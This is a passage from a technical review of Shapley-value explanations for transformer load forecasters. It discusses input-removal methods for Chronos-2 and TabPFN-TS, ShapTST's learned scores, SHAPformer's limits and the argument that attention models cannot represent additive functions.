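Some pretrained models can run with a shorter history or fewer covariates. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, used this to compute Shapley values for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS without further training. They shortened the history, marked load values as missing for Chronos-2 (or dropped those rows for TabPFN-TS), and left out covariates. This works on the same principle as blocking attention, but removes the information at the input.

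They divided past load into four periods and added three covariates, which makes seven groups and 128 subsets. An explanation took 5.12 seconds for Chronos-2 and 366.84 seconds for TabPFN-TS. Past load accounted for 89% of the total importance in Chronos-2 and 87% in TabPFN-TS. According to the scores, TabPFN-TS used the holiday flag, which also marks Sundays, to forecast lower load on Sundays, while Chronos-2 inferred the weekly pattern mainly from past load.

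These scores still depend on a chosen reference forecast. Neither model can forecast without any inputs, so Hertel and colleagues used the mean load of roughly the past year as the forecast for the empty subset. Raising that reference by 70 megawatts would lower each of the seven scores by 10 megawatts.

Subsets with covariates but no load are also a problem, because a pretrained model that receives only a holiday flag and a temperature has no information about whether the region uses 6 gigawatts or 60. Each of the four load periods is the first load period added in a quarter of all orders, and is then credited with revealing the region's general level. This may be one reason why the four periods had similar importance in Chronos-2 (20% to 24%), although one covers a single day and another many months.

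### Learning to output the scores

Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*, avoid running the model on many subsets when a user asks for an explanation. Their model, ShapTST, has a second output layer that estimates the Shapley values alongside the prediction. In training, they remove random time steps, variables or cells and penalise

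[v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{j∈S} φⱼ]²

where v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S remain, v(∅) is its output when none remain, and φⱼ is the estimated score of input *j*. The penalty is small when the scores of the remaining inputs add up to the change in output. Minimising it over suitably weighted random subsets leads towards Shapley values.

ShapTST sets removed inputs to zero instead of blocking attention to them, so its scores depend on the choice of zero as the replacement value. On four classification datasets, it produced explanations 3.5 to 4.7 times as fast as TimeSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model repeatedly. Their faithfulness scores were nearly equal. For example, ShapTST scored 0.688 and TimeSHAP 0.650 on activity recognition, and they scored 0.369 and 0.378 respectively on brain recordings. ShapTST's pretraining improved the classification performance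 of a basic transformer but made little difference to two stronger models.

ShapTST is fast, but each of its explanations has an unknown error. If the estimated scores don't sum to the right total, ShapTST spreads the difference equally over all cells. The total is then correct by construction, so it can't be used to check whether the individual scores are accurate. SHAPformer avoids this estimation error by running every subset.

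### What the scores leave out

Each additional group doubles the number of subsets. At SHAPformer's speed on the load data, 20 groups would take about 77 seconds and 30 groups about 22 hours. Scoring 168 past hours separately would require more than 10⁵⁰ subsets. Users who need finer scores have to sample the subsets, which gives approximate values.

The groups also determine how detailed the explanation can be. A single score for all of Tuesday's load can't show whether the evening peak or the night mattered. SHAPformer gives each covariate one score that covers both the past week and the forecast week. In one forecast that began on 1 December, the month raised the predicted load, although SHAPformer generally associates December with low load. Hertel and colleagues suggest that the November dates in the past week were the cause, but a single score for both weeks can't confirm this.

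A group can also get a high score without being necessary for the final forecast. Suppose past load alone, the weekday alone, and both together all give a forecast of 110, while using neither gives 100. Each gets a score of +5, yet removing either one from the complete input doesn't change the forecast. These scores are reasonable for finding which inputs carry useful information, but misleading for judging what would happen if one data feed failed. The forecast without that feed, which SHAPformer has already calculated, shows this directly.

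SHAPformer's scores explain its own forecasts and may not apply as accurately to an ordinary transformer. On real load data, SHAPformer assigned much more importance to past load, while PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP attributed more of the ordinary transformer's forecasts to the hour and weekday. Both the models and the methods of removing inputs differed, so the comparison can't show which caused the disagreement. A company that uses an ordinary transformer would have to replace it with SHAPformer for these explanations to apply to its forecasts.

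Blocking tokens in the existing model is possible but risky. A forecaster that always received seven days of load in training hasn't learned to forecast from three, so its forecast might change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the missing days were informative. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* recommends training or fine-tuning with random masking for this reason. A user can check for the problem by comparing the blocked model's error with that of a small model trained only on the remaining inputs. If the blocked model does much worse, its removal scores aren't reliable.

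### Can a transformer's behaviour be divided into a sum?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, raise a more basic objection. An additive model gives each token a fixed score, which may depend on its position, and adds up the scores:

F = b + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

They prove that a transformer without position vectors can't represent such a function for inputs of every length, except in trivial cases such as a constant output. The proof considers a text that repeats one word. All copies have the same value vector, and the attention weights sum to one, so the attention output is the same for one copy as for ten. The same argument applies to each further layer. An additive model with a score of 1.5 per copy, however, would output 1.5 for one copy and 15 for ten (leaving out the constant b).

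A model could in principle use position vectors to count the copies, but Leemann and colleagues argue that its FFN would then have to undo the softmax for a huge number of possible inputs. In their experiments, standard language models with position vectors also failed to learn a simple additive rule. Their output stayed almost constant as the word "perfect" was repeated, so SHAP scores for "perfect" were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, compared with the rule that generated the data.

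The theorem's proof needs inputs of different lengths, so it doesn't rule out an additive forecaster with a fixed window. For example, with 168 tokens and equal attention weights, the attention output is the sum of the values divided by 168, and a linear output layer keeps it additive.

However, blocking tokens creates such inputs. If load has been flat for a week and the tokens contain no position information, blocking three days doesn't change the attention output, because the average over the remaining four days is the same as over all seven. The effect of removing several days therefore isn't the sum of the effects of removing each day separately. Position vectors weaken this argument for real forecasters, but the softmax still redistributes the weight of every blocked token to the remaining ones.

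Shapley values remain well defined in this situation, and they still add up to the difference between the complete forecast and the forecast from no inputs. But they can't predict the effect of every partial removal. In the earlier example, the holiday flag's score of −15 implies a forecast of 125 without it, but the model actually forecasts 130.

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores, a value *v* and an importance *s*, and combining them through a softmax:

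F = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The Monday example has this form, with importances of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 0.1, 3 and −1. These six numbers give the correct output for every subset of the days, including 0.71 for all three days and 1.92 without Monday. No set of three additive scores can do this for every subset.

When up to ten tokens were removed from texts, the two-score method predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. But SHAP did equally well on average in a test that used only the order of the scores. The additivity objection therefore matters more to users who want to calculate how much the forecast would change without certain inputs than to those who only want a ranking. Leemann and colleagues tested text classifiers, so the size of the improvement for numerical series is unknown.
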